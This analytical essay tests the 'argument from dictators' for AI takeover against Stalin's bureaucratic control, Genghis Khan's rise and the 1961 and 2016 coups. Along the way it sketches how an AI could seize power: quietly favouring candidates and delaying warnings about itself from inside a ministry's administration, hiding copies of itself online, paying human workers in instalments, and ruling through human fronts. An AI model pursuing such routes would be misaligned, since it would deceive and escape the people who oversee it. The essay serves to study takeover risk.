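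This episode fits poorly with the argument from dictators. In his last winter, Lenin was close to being a ruler who acts only through words. He could barely move, but he could still dictate, and no one in the party had more authority. Yet his words failed to remove one official, because other people decided who would hear them and when. Stalin was much better placed because he managed the flow of paper. An AI whose messages pass through its operators would have Lenin's problem.

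### How Trotsky lost

Trotsky helped organise the seizure of power in 1917, then built the Red Army, and was the revolution's most celebrated speaker apart from Lenin. He would have been hard to beat if oratory had decided who succeeded Lenin.

In the autumn of 1923 Trotsky attacked the practice of appointing party secretaries from above and called for more democracy inside the party. The cause was popular with students and some Moscow party cells, but it threatened the secretaries, whom members could then vote out. At the party conference of January 1924, only three of the 128 voting delegates sided with the opposition, and the conference condemned it. Trotsky, who was ill, had already left for the Black Sea. Lenin died a few days later. Trotsky missed the funeral, and afterwards claimed that Stalin had misled him by telegram about the date.

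That autumn Trotsky tried again with an essay, *The Lessons of October*, in which he reminded readers that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the 1917 uprising. They and Stalin replied by bringing up insults that he and Lenin had written about each other before Trotsky joined the Bolsheviks in 1917. Trotsky lost the war ministry in January 1925 and his party membership in 1927, and Stalin had him deported in 1929.

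*Pfeffer on the limitations of intelligence as a path to power* quotes the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer, who argues that exceptionally clever people may think they can do everything alone, fail to inform possible allies and become arrogant. This describes Trotsky rather well, but his character only partly explains his defeat. Several colleagues also feared that Trotsky, who had founded the Red Army, would become a Russian Napoleon, and they allied with Stalin to stop him.

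The congress of December 1925 is better evidence for the power of appointments. By then Zinoviev and Kamenev had turned against Stalin, and Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not unite the leadership. They lost by 559 votes to 65. Nearly all their support came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev ran the party organisation. The delegates all heard the same speeches, but they voted according to who controlled the organisation that sent them. Stalin then sent his own men to Leningrad to replace Zinoviev's.

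Stalin used procedure again against his next rivals, the party's right wing. Rees writes that in 1928 Stalin overcame them in the Politburo by giving votes to members of the party's disciplinary commission.

Rees thinks that historians may have exaggerated the Secretariat's role, and notes that Stalin attended none of its formal meetings from 1929 onwards. His absence is weak evidence about the years before 1929, when he still had rivals. Stronger evidence is that the party's central offices made about 10,000 appointments in his first year, far too many for him to have picked each person for loyalty. The secretaries probably backed him less out of gratitude than to keep their jobs, which they could have lost in the elections his opponents were promising. Rees also rejects the legend that Stalin was a mediocrity. People who knew the party well considered him the favourite to succeed Lenin,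 and he had a reputation as a skilled political fighter with an enormous capacity for administrative work.

### Governing by letter and telegram

Once Stalin had beaten his rivals, the Politburo, the committee that was supposed to rule the country, gradually stopped meeting. Rees counts 47 meetings in 1932, 24 in 1933 and nine in 1936. He finds none in the second half of 1937, at the height of the killing. Officials instead circulated proposals for approval to the members, who had the right to object but very rarely did.

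Stalin also spent long summers in the south. He missed every Politburo meeting between 1 June and 1 September 1932, while the policies that led to mass famine were taking shape, but he kept governing by letter and telegram. In busy periods he and his deputy Lazar Kaganovich might send each other three or four long telegrams apiece in a day. In July 1932 he wrote to propose a new law making death the standard penalty for stealing collective-farm property, and the government issued it on 7 August. In September 1936 he and a colleague telegraphed from the resort of Sochi that Nikolai Ezhov must take over the NKVD, the secret police, and Ezhov had the job the next day.

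Many of Stalin's orders were only a few words long. In *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their biography of Ezhov, Jansen and Petrov (2002) quote Stalin's note on a report about arrests of supposed Polish spies: "Very good! Dig up and purge this Polish espionage mud". They also describe lists of prominent people whose sentences the NKVD had decided before any trial. According to Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country, Stalin received 383 such lists in 1937 and 1938. By signing them, he and a few colleagues approved 38,679 death sentences, including 3,167 on 12 September 1938.

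### One order, from Moscow to Tiumen

Most victims of those two years were ordinary people who died under quotas, and Stalin never saw their names. The main quota order, number 00447, can be traced down to one Siberian province, Omsk.

On 2 July 1937 Stalin ordered regional party and police chiefs to register former kulaks (peasants the authorities had classed as rich) and criminals who had returned home after their sentences. The most hostile were to be brought before a troika, a panel of three officials, and shot. The chiefs had five days to propose the panels' members and estimate the number of victims.

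Ezhov spent the rest of the month preparing detailed instructions and met Stalin fifteen times, by Gregory's count in the chapter of his book titled *The Great Terror*. Ezhov's deputy, Mikhail Frinovskii, wrote the text. Stalin had his secretary send it round the Politburo for a vote whose result nobody doubted, and Ezhov signed it on 30 July. The order set targets of 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. The Politburo also approved 75 million rubles for expenses, including prisoners' rail fares to the camps.

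Omsk's quota was 1,000 people to shoot and 2,500 to imprison. Its police chief, E. P. Salyn', is said to have protested against the quotas at a meeting in Moscow. Jansen and Petrov doubt the story that Ezhov had him arrested on the spot, but he lost his post on 23 July and was arrested on 10 August. His successor, G. F. Gorbach, made no such protest. By 1 August, four days before the operation was to start, the Omsk police had already arrested more than 3,000 people. According to NeMoskva (2025), a Russian news site, the chairman of Omsk's troika asked Moscow for higher limits and boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, after the Soviet workers known for beating production targets.

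On 13 August Gorbach telegraphed that he had arrested 5,444 people in the category for execution, and asked to raise the limit from 1,000 to 8,000. Stalin wrote on the telegram that he was in favour. By 10 December the troika had condemned 11,050 people to death. Gorbach's successor wrote to Ezhov asking him to approve the last 50, who were over the latest quota.

The killing took place in towns like Tiumen, then part of Omsk province. Under the order, one operational group of NKVD men arrested the victims, interrogated them, prepared the files and carried out the sentences. A member of the Tiumen group later testified that he sometimes presented 50 or 60 cases to the troika in an hour. The group shot the condemned in a basement room and took the bodies to a cemetery outside town. The men were acting on an order signed by Ezhov, under a limit that Stalin had raised with one handwritten line,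 and most of them had probably never met either man.

Officials in other provinces did the same. The Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, lists a Politburo decision of 31 January 1938 to raise quotas in 22 republics and regions. Four days later, officials in the Gorky region telegraphed Stalin and Ezhov to ask for a larger quota. By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 386,798 people to death under Order 00447, five times the original target.

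Historians disagree about how much of the terror came from the top. Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Jansen and Petrov quote with approval, calls it "a purposeful operation, planned on a state scale". He accepts that local officials showed initiative, but says the centre planned for it. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD order 00447* gives the provinces a larger part, and describes how they interacted with Moscow over the choice of victims, the first limits and the final toll. The Omsk papers fit both accounts. Local officials pushed the numbers up, but they were competing to please a superior who had just removed a reluctant colleague, and they still asked permission for 50 extra deaths. Stalin kept a tighter hold on his subordinates than Hitler, whose officials often had to guess what he wanted.

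### Lee's objection

All this gives sceptics about AI a good argument. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises five reasons for not fearing a takeover by machines, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee published at Vox in August 2014. His fourth was: "To get power, relationships are more important than intelligence." Lee observed that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. He argued that taking over the world would need thousands of people to cooperate, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at recruiting them for an evil plot.

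His other reasons were that solving hard problems takes practical experience nobody has written down, that machines depend on people for energy and repairs, that computers could not imitate a brain accurately enough, and that intelligence will lose value as it becomes common. The dependence on people supports his fourth reason, since a machine that needs human workers needs a way to get them to cooperate.

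Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar objection, using Stalin as his example. He writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which he finds absurd. He concludes that power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He argues that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding does not make them good at gaining power, though he doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

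Stalin's career supports much of this. The provincial secretaries had posts to protect, and the men in Tiumen belonged to a police force that the civil war had created. But "trust" is too warm a word for what held the system together by 1937. Rees says Stalin's colleagues regarded him with a certain awe, and after 1936 with fear.

But Lee's comparison with a human scientist leaves out how Stalin gained power. Stalin beat Trotsky because he held a post through which he dealt with thousands of officials, not because he was cleverer. A scientist in a laboratory has no such post. The objection therefore counts against the strong conclusion, but it doesn't rule out that an AI already in the right position could gain power.

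### Inheriting an apparatus

Much of a General Secretary's work in the 1920s was keeping files on staff, suggesting names for vacancies, drawing up agendas, circulating drafts and checking whether people had carried out decisions. These tasks need no physical action, and organisations might well hand them to software. An AI that did them for a ministry would not have to build an organisation, because it would start inside one whose staff already followed written instructions. It could favour some candidates, or delay a rival's proposal or a warning to the minister about itself. A reader's comment under a repost of Patel's essay adds that thousands of copies of an AI could work together towards the same goals, which no human official can do.

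People who work with a suspect AI system might also have reasons to leave it in place. Zinoviev and Kamenev knew that Lenin had warned against Stalin, but they kept him because he was useful against Trotsky. Two departments could easily do the same, each keeping a suspect system because it helps them against the other.

The parallel is weaker on loyalty. Provincial secretaries knew that Stalin could protect them. If an AI secretly favored a candidate on a shortlist and that candidate got the job, they would thank the minister, not the AI. If the AI told people what it could do for them, someone might report it. Stalin also had a seat and a vote in the Politburo, so he could bargain as a party leader. An AI could take over the Secretariat's work without gaining a seat or a vote.

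### What paper did not give him

Stalin spent a great deal of time in meetings because written messages were not enough. The diary of his Kremlin office records meetings with more than 7,000 people between 1924 and 1953. Rees argues that in the 1930s real power passed from the Politburo to these meetings, which took place almost daily when Stalin was in Moscow and often went on into the early hours. Junior officials gave him information there that their bosses might have kept from him. Senior officials knew that he could call them in at any time to answer personally for their work, and the meetings gave him an authority that none of his colleagues had.

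In the summer of 1937 Stalin did not take his usual holiday, and he did not resume the habit until 1945. Jansen and Petrov think he felt that conditions demanded his constant presence. He had run the country by telegram in 1932. He apparently did not want to run the terror that way, although the expected war was another reason to stay.

Ezhov gave some instructions orally. Before the operation began, he summoned regional police chiefs to Moscow to go through the quotas with each of them. According to some who were there, he told them that some innocent people would die too, allowed "physical methods" in interrogation, and ordered one chief to shoot prisoners over seventy. These accounts come from men whom the NKVD later arrested and interrogated, so the details may be unreliable. But it makes sense that a superior would tell his men in private how far they could go.

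An AI could do much of this through a screen. It could also do what Stalin could not, which is question 7,000 officials in an afternoon and compare their answers with the files. The fear in those meetings came from what the police might do afterwards, so a video call from someone with the same police force behind him would probably frighten people nearly as much.

The dinners are harder to replace. In his later years Stalin kept his inner circle at his country house until dawn, made them drink and watched what they said. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, a guest in the 1940s, thought much of Soviet policy took shape at these dinners. Stalin was already secure by then, but socialising had also mattered during his rise. Trotsky wrote in his autobiography that he stayed away from the new leaders' visits, drinking parties and trips to the ballet because they bored him, and that the leaders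 felt he did not belong. Stalin's closest allies included men he had known in the revolutionary underground and the civil war, such as Vyacheslav Molotov, Kliment Voroshilov and Sergo Ordzhonikidze. He valued that shared past, and in 1931 he worried that quarrels would split a group formed, as he put it, in common struggle.

Stalin is therefore a good precedent for exercising power through messages, since one handwritten line from him was enough to have thousands of people killed in a province far from Moscow. He is a weaker precedent for gaining power this way, because he had spent two decades among the people whose support he needed before he rose through paperwork, though he was not the party's best speaker.

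## Genghis Khan and the uses of a ruler's body

Genghis Khan is the hardest of Ord's three rulers to fit into the argument from dictators. He started with no party and no office, and nearly everything he did on the way to power needed a body. He fought in battles, married into another tribe and camped for months beside men whose help he wanted. Yet by the end of his life, armies thousands of kilometres away carried out his orders.

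Much of what historians know about Genghis Khan's rise comes from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century chronicle by an unknown author close to the Mongol court. Igor de Rachewiltz (2015) translates it in full in *The Secret History of the Mongols*. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Secret History of the Mongols*, some of its dates are wrong by up to 12 years, and editors changed the text after 1229. The speeches are probably literary inventions. But the author includes events that embarrassed the ruling family and that official chroniclers left out, which is a reason to take the story seriously. Paul Ratchnevsky, a biographer of Genghis Khan, notes that the author liked to stress his hero's charisma, so the scenes in which strangers risk their lives for him may be embellished.

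### From outcast to khan

Genghis Khan, known as Temüjin until 1206, was born around 1162, the son of a Mongol chieftain. When he was about eight, some Tatars poisoned his father, and most of his father's people abandoned the widow and her children. The family lived on roots, fish and small game. Temüjin and his younger brother Qasar quarrelled over food with their older half-brother Behter, who was also a rival heir, and ambushed and killed him.

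The Tayichiud, a clan that had once followed his father, later took Temüjin prisoner. He escaped during a feast and hid in a river. Sorkan-Shira, a man from the Tayichiud camp, saw him there but did not report him, and sheltered him for three days.

At fifteen Temüjin married Börte, the daughter of an Onggirat chieftain. Her mother brought a valuable sable coat as a gift, and Temüjin gave it to Toghrul, the khan of the powerful Kereit, who had been his father's sworn brother. Toghrul took him under his protection. When Merkit raiders carried off Börte, Toghrul and a young chief called Jamukha brought armies to get her back. Jamukha and Temüjin had sworn brotherhood at eleven, exchanging knucklebones and arrows.

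The two friends then camped together for a year and a half before parting, and by about 1187 they were at war. Jamukha won the first battle and reportedly boiled seventy prisoners alive afterwards. Some of his followers were disgusted and went over to Temüjin. The sources contain almost nothing about the next decade, which Ratchnevsky and the historian Timothy May think Temüjin spent largely in the service of the Jin dynasty in north China.

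Temüjin was back on the steppe by 1196. Over the next few years he and Toghrul defeated their neighbours, including a coalition that Jamukha led. In 1203 Toghrul, who had come to see him as a threat, attacked and badly defeated him. Temüjin gathered new forces over the summer and conquered the Kereit that autumn. He defeated the Naiman, his last strong rivals, in 1204 and had Jamukha executed. An assembly in 1206 recognised him as Genghis Khan, sole ruler of the Mongolian steppe.

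### What his body did

We can better judge how much each bodily act contributed by looking for a time when Temüjin managed without it, or for a rival who did it better and still lost.

Physical strength mattered least. In the *Secret History*, Temüjin's mother says that his talent lay in his mind and his brother Qasar's in strength and archery, and Qasar never ruled. Büri Bökö, the strongest wrestler of his people, is a very clear example of Ord's point that a strong man can lose to someone with more people behind him. He belonged to a clan that had defied Temüjin, and Temüjin made him wrestle Belgutei, Temüjin's half-brother. Büri Bökö could normally pin Belgutei with one hand, but in de Rachewiltz's translation he lets himself fall because he is afraid of the khan. Temüjin bites his lip as a signal, and Belgutei breaks the wrestler's back.

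Sharing danger did more for him. In one battle an arrow hit Temüjin in the neck. His companion Jelme sucked blood from the wound until midnight, then crept into the enemy camp in only his trousers to find him something to drink. If caught, Jelme planned to say that he had been about to desert and that Temüjin's men had taken his clothes. After the defeat of 1203, Temüjin retreated with a small band to a lake or river called Baljuna. His companions there came from nine tribes and included Christians, Muslims and Buddhists, and he swore to share with them whatever was sweet or bitter. The *Secret History* leaves out this oath, but other chronicles record it. If he had sent the oath by messenger from a safe camp, he would have been offering to share a hardship he was not suffering.

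Most of Genghis Khan's later soldiers never saw him in danger, and many fought under generals far away from him. The risks he took probably mattered most to his first few hundred followers, who had little else to judge him by.

Enemies could also capture or kill him, but that danger gave people the chance to do him favours he would remember. Sorkan-Shira risked his family's lives to help him when he was a boy with nothing. Years later Genghis Khan gave Sorkan-Shira pastureland and legal privileges that his descendants would keep, so other people could see that the khan rewarded those who helped him. An AI has no body to rescue, although an employee who hid a copy of one from its owners would be taking a comparable risk.

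Marriage gave Temüjin allies whose interests overlapped with his. After he conquered the Kereit, he married one of their princesses and gave her sister to his son Tolui. He also promised a daughter to the ruling family of the Ongud, who had warned him of a Naiman attack. If the families later fought, each would endanger its own grandchildren. Some of these matches used his children's bodies instead of his, but the children had to be his, and an AI has no children.

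Genghis Khan's heirs also allowed his promises to outlast him. Before he left for Central Asia, one of his wives asked who would rule when he died, and he settled on his third son, Ögedei. A man whose grant was meant to pass to his descendants needed to know that the next khan would honour it. An AI need not die of old age, so it may not require an heir, but people would have to believe that it would still be running and keeping the same promises in thirty years.

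Kinship was still an unreliable bond. Temüjin killed one half-brother and never trusted Qasar. In 1202 he ordered his men not to stop for plunder during a battle against the Tatars, because he would divide it afterwards. When his uncle and two other relatives disobeyed, he confiscated what they had taken, and they later joined his enemies. Most of the men who stood by him at Baljuna were not related to him.

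Eating, travelling and sleeping beside someone was an even weaker guarantee of loyalty. Temüjin and Jamukha renewed their oath, exchanged golden belts and slept under one blanket, but within a few years they were trying to kill each other. Living together lets people see how a leader behaves when he is tired or short of food. But many of those who left Jamukha for Temüjin seem to have acted on Temüjin's reputation for generosity, which could reach people who had never met him.

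### An empire run on spoken orders

After 1206 Genghis Khan broke up the tribes that had produced so many of these betrayals. He conscripted every man between fifteen and seventy into units of ten, which were grouped into hundreds and thousands. There were 95 units of a thousand, and his two most senior companions each commanded ten thousand men. He scattered the warriors of defeated tribes among different units so that they could not rebel together. In such a system an officer needs to talk to only ten subordinates, and an order given to a commander of ten thousand can reach each of his soldiers in four steps.

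He also enlarged his bodyguard from 1,150 men to 10,000. Its members were sons and younger brothers of his commanders, and they served as his household staff and trained for commands of their own. They were also hostages, because a general on a distant frontier had a son beside the khan's tent who would suffer if the general rebelled. The son might also win promotion if he did well. In de Rachewiltz's translation, Genghis Khan ranks an ordinary guardsman above the commander of a thousand outside the guard.

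Few Mongols could read, so messengers memorized orders, and verse made long ones easier to remember. Genghis Khan had scribes write Mongolian in the script of the Uighurs, a neighbouring Turkic people, and told Shigi Qutuqu, a foundling his family had adopted, to keep a written record of legal judgments. Official riders changed horses at relay stations, which existed in some form under Genghis Khan. Ögedei turned them into a regular network in the 1230s. Marco Polo later claimed that urgent messengers could cover more than 200 miles in a day.

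The *Secret History* includes the orders that Genghis Khan gave his general Subutai before sending him after some fleeing Merkits. Subutai was to spare the horses before they grew thin and stop the men from hunting too much along the way. If a soldier disobeyed, Subutai was to send him back if the khan knew him personally, and otherwise behead him on the spot. Genghis Khan also told Subutai's men to behave as if he could see them. The *Secret History* dates this campaign to 1205, while many historians put it about a dozen years later. Either way, the orders are a good example of command through words, because Genghis Khan relied on others to pursue the Merkits and to judge and punish disobedient soldiers.

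Subutai later went much further, when he and another general, Jebe, led an army around the Caspian Sea and fought in Georgia and the lands of the Rus. Muqali, one of the two commanders of ten thousand, ran the war in north China from 1217 while Genghis Khan was in Central Asia. Sending Genghis Khan a question and getting his answer could take months at those distances, so the generals had to decide most things for themselves.

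In one story, Genghis Khan's commanders carried out his orders after he died. His death came in August 1227, during a campaign against the kingdom of Western Xia. According to the Persian historian Rashid al-Din, he had told his commanders to hide his death until the enemy's king came out to surrender, and then to kill the king and his people. Rashid al-Din was writing an official history some eighty years later, but the story is plausible because the commanders had their own good reasons to finish the war.

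Unlike Stalin, who inherited most of his apparatus, Genghis Khan built his own, and the men at the top had been with him when he was poor.

Genghis Khan's treatment of a shaman named Kokechu shows the danger of relying on words alone. Kokechu claimed to speak for Heaven and had proclaimed Temüjin as Genghis Khan. He was popular with ordinary Mongols, but his influence came mostly from his words and people's belief in his powers. When he began to say that Heaven might prefer Genghis Khan's brother Qasar as ruler, Genghis Khan let his youngest brother, Temüge, challenge him to a wrestling match, and three men waiting outside the tent broke Kokechu's back. An AI can't be killed that way, but a rival with access to its computers could switch it off.

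### The embodiment objection

Temüjin's rise suggests a general objection to the argument from dictators, called the embodiment objection. It holds that people trust a leader who has something to lose and whom they can punish. An AI cannot bleed or go hungry with its followers, and it has no daughter living among them. People would have no reason to believe its promises, so it could not gather a following. A robot body would hardly help, because it would give the AI strength, which Temüjin needed least, and the AI could replace the robot if someone destroyed it.

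Two messages from 1203 illustrate the point, if the *Secret History* is accurate. After his defeat, Temüjin sent messengers to Toghrul to recite a long list of reproaches and remind him of the times Temüjin had come to his aid. Toghrul was sorry, so he pricked his little finger, let some blood drip into a birch-bark box and sent it to Temüjin as a pledge that he meant him no harm. But his son Senggum wanted war, and the war went ahead. Making the pledge had required only a pinprick, and Toghrul lost nothing more by breaking it.

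That autumn Temüjin sent Toghrul a second message, supposedly from Qasar. It said that Qasar could not find his brother, was sleeping in the open, and wanted to return to his wife and sons, who were in Toghrul's camp. Toghrul believed it, sent a man to fetch Qasar and carried on feasting. Temüjin surrounded the camp and won after three days of fighting. Toghrul had good reason to believe the message, because Qasar would have endangered his wife and sons by lying. Temüjin took advantage of that, at some risk to Qasar's family.

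Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a chief promises a herdsman 20 sheep for fighting in a battle. Once the battle is over, the chief gains 20 sheep by breaking his word. If the herdsman can only complain, and his complaints would lose the chief goodwill worth 5 sheep, he should expect the chief to cheat him. Now suppose the chief's daughter has married into the herdsman's clan, and cheating would end an alliance worth 50 sheep. The chief would lose 30 sheep overall by cheating, so the herdsman can believe him even if he thinks the chief is a scoundrel.

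The chance of being caught matters too. If the clan would discover only one broken promise in four, the chief's expected loss is a quarter of 50, or 12.5 sheep, which is less than the 20 he gains. In general, a promise from a purely selfish person is believable when

*p × L > G*

where *G* is what he gains by breaking it, *L* is what he loses if others find out and punish him, and *p* is the chance that they do.

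A costly signal is something a person does beforehand that would not be worth doing unless he were sincere. Suppose the sable coat was worth 50 sheep. A young man who wanted years of Toghrul's protection, worth 200 sheep to him, would still gain by giving it away. A swindler who planned to steal 30 sheep and run would end up 20 sheep worse off. Toghrul could therefore learn something from the coat that he could not have learned from a speech, which a swindler could make as easily as a sincere man.

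### How far the objection reaches

Taken literally, the objection would rule out trusting many things that people already trust, because they have no body either. People leave their savings with a bank because they can sue it, regulators can fine it, and a bad reputation would ruin it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) about a company's legal "right" to be sued. The right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. The other party needs some way to punish a broken promise, and a human body is only the oldest means of providing one.

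Followers could also punish an AI without physically hurting it, by leaving. People on the steppe usually dealt with a bad chief this way, and Jamukha lost followers after he boiled his prisoners. An AI that needed its followers would have the same reason as Temüjin to treat them well.

But an AI's promises are harder to believe than a bank's or a chief's. In Ord's sketch of a takeover, the AI hides thousands of copies of itself around the internet. This protects it, but it also makes *L* very small, because deleting one copy barely hurts it. The safer an AI is from punishment, the less reason anyone has to believe its promises. It could try to solve this by giving someone real power to shut it down, but it would have to give up that protection.

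People would also have to guess what the AI cares about. Toghrul knew what a wife and sons meant to Qasar because he was a father himself. Someone threatening to delete an AI's files can't be sure whether the AI minds or is only pretending to. The fear of losing followers restrains the AI only while it needs them, and recruits helping it automate the power stations might well ask what will happen to them when they finish.

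The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that tries to gain power openly by asking people to risk their lives for a promise. It matters less once a ruler has power. After 1206 hardly anyone could punish Genghis Khan, and a soldier obeyed partly because he feared what his own officer would do to him. That required him to believe the threat but not to trust the khan. John of Plano Carpini, a papal envoy who visited the Mongols in the 1240s, reported that if a few men in a unit of ten ran away in battle, the Mongols put all ten to death.

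### Three ways around it

An AI could pay people in advance, so that they would not have to trust it. A man who already has £1,000 in his account doesn't care whether the sender has a body. But the AI would then have to trust him not to keep the money and do nothing. It could split the job into ten parts and pay £100 before each. He could then steal at most £100, and would lose the later payments if he did. This should work for ordinary jobs such as renting a warehouse or moving equipment. It works badly when a job is dangerous or illegal, because the worker may decide that no later payment is worth prison. Hired workers are also loyal only while the AI can pay them. The men at Baljuna stayed with Genghis Khan when he had just lost nearly everything, and hired men would probably have gone home.

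An AI could also build up a record of kept promises. Temüjin's reputation drew people to him, and the order of 1202 depended on it, because a soldier who rode past a loaded cart had to believe that he would get his share later. An AI could deal with millions of people, which would make its record much longer, and it could let anyone check how it had treated them. But an honest AI and a patient cheat would both keep small promises. Suppose an AI has kept 10,000 promises, each of which it could have broken for a gain of £10, and now makes one that it could break for £10 million. A cheat would gladly have given up the first £100,000 to reach this point. The AI's owners might also retrain it in the meantime, so that it no longer behaves like the system that earned the record.

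The third way is to work through people who already have what the AI lacks. A company director could sign its contracts, or a politician could make its promises in public. Voters could remove the politician and courts could jail him, so others would have the usual reasons to believe him. Similarly, when Temüjin was young and few people had reason to follow him, they could see from Toghrul's protection that he was worth backing.

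The Mongols' successors provide an even closer precedent. By the fourteenth century, people across much of Central Asia accepted only a descendant of Genghis Khan as a khan. Timur, who conquered from Anatolia to northern India, was not a descendant, so he kept a puppet khan from the family, ruled in that khan's name, and married a princess of the line. He lacked the one bodily qualification that mattered, the right ancestry, but could still rule through someone who had it.

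But Timur's puppets could not get rid of him, because the army was his. An AI's human partner could drop it and keep the followers, much like the dictator whom Bengio and colleagues imagine. The partner would also need his own reason to trust the AI before he risked his reputation on it, so the AI would still have to win trust, though from one person instead of thousands. Such arrangements can go wrong, as when Toghrul, after sponsoring Temüjin for years, tried to destroy him when he grew too strong.

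## Leaders who commanded from a distance

The presence objection to the argument from dictators is that when obeying is dangerous, people follow only a leader who is physically with them. The generals who carried out Genghis Khan's orders in distant countries had first spent years beside him. A stranger's voice on the radio might have much less influence over people. If the objection is right, an AI would have trouble getting people to obey dangerous orders, because it is never physically with anyone.

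Coups are a good test of this objection because soldiers hear contradictory orders from two sides within a few hours, and may die if they obey the wrong one. In Algeria in 1961 and in Turkey in 2016, part of the army rebelled while the president was elsewhere, and he responded with a broadcast.

### De Gaulle and the transistor radios

By April 1961 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years, and President Charles de Gaulle had come to accept that Algeria might become independent. On the night of 21 April, paratroopers under a group of retired generals seized Algiers to stop him. Two of the generals, Maurice Challe and Raoul Salan, had each commanded all the French forces in Algeria. While de Gaulle was in Paris, they were in Algeria, where many officers had served under them, and they held the local radio station.

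De Gaulle spoke to the nation on Sunday 23 April and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. He also announced that he would use Article 16 of the constitution, which put him in personal control of the state. He wore his wartime brigadier's uniform, according to a photograph caption at Google Arts & Culture.

Most of the soldiers in Algeria were young conscripts, and many of them heard de Gaulle's speech on cheap transistor radios. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, describes the response. People copied the speech onto leaflets and passed them around the colony. Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the rebels' orders. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria so that the rebels could not use them to invade France, and other pilots pretended that their planes had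 broken down. In France, hundreds of people blocked the airfield runways with vehicles, and 10 million workers joined a one-hour strike on the Monday. By the night of 25 April the putsch had collapsed.

But *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, a French article on radio in the war, points out that the rebel generals also spoke to the soldiers directly by radio. So the radio can't explain why de Gaulle won. The conscripts had their own reasons to prefer him, because the rebels wanted to prolong a war that most conscripts were waiting to leave. That January, about three-quarters of voters had backed self-determination for Algeria in a referendum. Some conscripts did much more than stay in barracks. The Communist newspaper *L'Humanité* printed soldiers' letters about men who sabotaged communications and replaced rebel officers with men from the ranks, though it had an interest in printing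 the boldest stories it received.

De Gaulle's speech probably changed few minds about Algeria. He told men who already disliked the putsch that the law was on their side if they refused to join it. They also knew that everyone else had just heard the same thing, which may have mattered more.

### Coups as a guessing game

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in his book *Seizing Power*, for which he collected data on every coup attempt he could identify between 1950 and 2000. According to Lawfare's review, he compares three views of coups: as battles, won by the side with more firepower; as elections, won by the side that more soldiers support; and as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Singh rejects the first two and adopts the third, according to War on the Rocks. An officer in the middle of a coup has very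 little idea who is winning, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* calls picking the losing side supremely dangerous. So he joins the side he thinks most other officers will join.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 1 to an officer, whichever side it is. Losing with the government is worth −1, because the rebels will dismiss him. Losing with the rebels is worth −2, because the government will try him for treason. If he thinks the rebels' chance of winning is *p*, his two choices are worth on average:

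- joining the rebels: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2
- staying with the government: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Joining the rebels is better only if 3*p* − 2 is greater than 1 − 2*p*, which means *p* must be above 0.6. An officer who puts the rebels' chance at 0.65 will join them, since joining is worth −0.05 to him and staying loyal is worth −0.30. If he then hears the president on the radio and lowers his estimate to 0.55, joining is worth −0.35 and staying loyal −0.10, so he stays loyal. The broadcast reversed his choice by changing what he expects other people to do, without changing his opinion of the president, the rebels or the war.

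When he changes sides, the next officer has a reason to lower his own estimate, so a small change can spread. Plotters rely on the same effect. According to Australian Outlook's review, Singh says they bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them, which he calls "making a fact".

Singh's reasoning also explains why a broadcast works better than the same message sent to each officer separately. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview in which he says that what matters is that "you know that everybody else has heard the same thing as you have". Suppose the president had telephoned our officer privately. The officer would know that the president was free and fighting back, but the other commanders might have heard nothing and be about to join the rebels. His estimate might fall only to 0.62, and he would still join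 the rebels. Singh takes this idea from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In a coup, a speech on every channel at once might therefore do more than better arguments made in private. People often picture a persuasive AI talking privately to millions of people and finding the right argument for each of them. That may be a good way to change opinions, but in a coup each listener would wonder what the AI had told everyone else.

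The example leaves out that real officers can also wait. If waiting is worth 0, the officer joins the rebels only when *p* is above two-thirds and defends the government only when *p* is below one-half. In between, he stays in his barracks, as most of the conscripts in Algeria did. Waiting usually helps a government more than it helps rebels, because the rebels need people to do something new, such as flying paratroopers to Paris.

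Nobody records officers' estimates during a coup, so Singh's account is hard to test directly. Australian Outlook reports that he found a strong relationship between the plotters' rank and their success. That fits his account, since a senior general can claim more convincingly that the army is with him. But it also fits the idea that coups are battles, because senior generals command more troops.

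### Erdoğan's telephone call

On the evening of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul and put tanks on the streets. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was on holiday at Marmaris, on the south-west coast. The plotters took over the state broadcaster, TRT, and forced a presenter to read a statement saying they controlled the country. But they did not control the internet or the phone networks, and they forced the private channel CNN Türk off the air only later in the night (The Intercept, 2016).

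Soon after midnight Erdoğan made a video call to CNN Türk, and the presenter held her phone up to the camera. He blamed a minority within the military and called on people to go to the squares and airports. The Express Tribune's *Turkish President addresses the country on FaceTime during coup attempt* (2016) describes him as looking rattled and contrasts the call with the speeches he gave to huge audiences almost every day.

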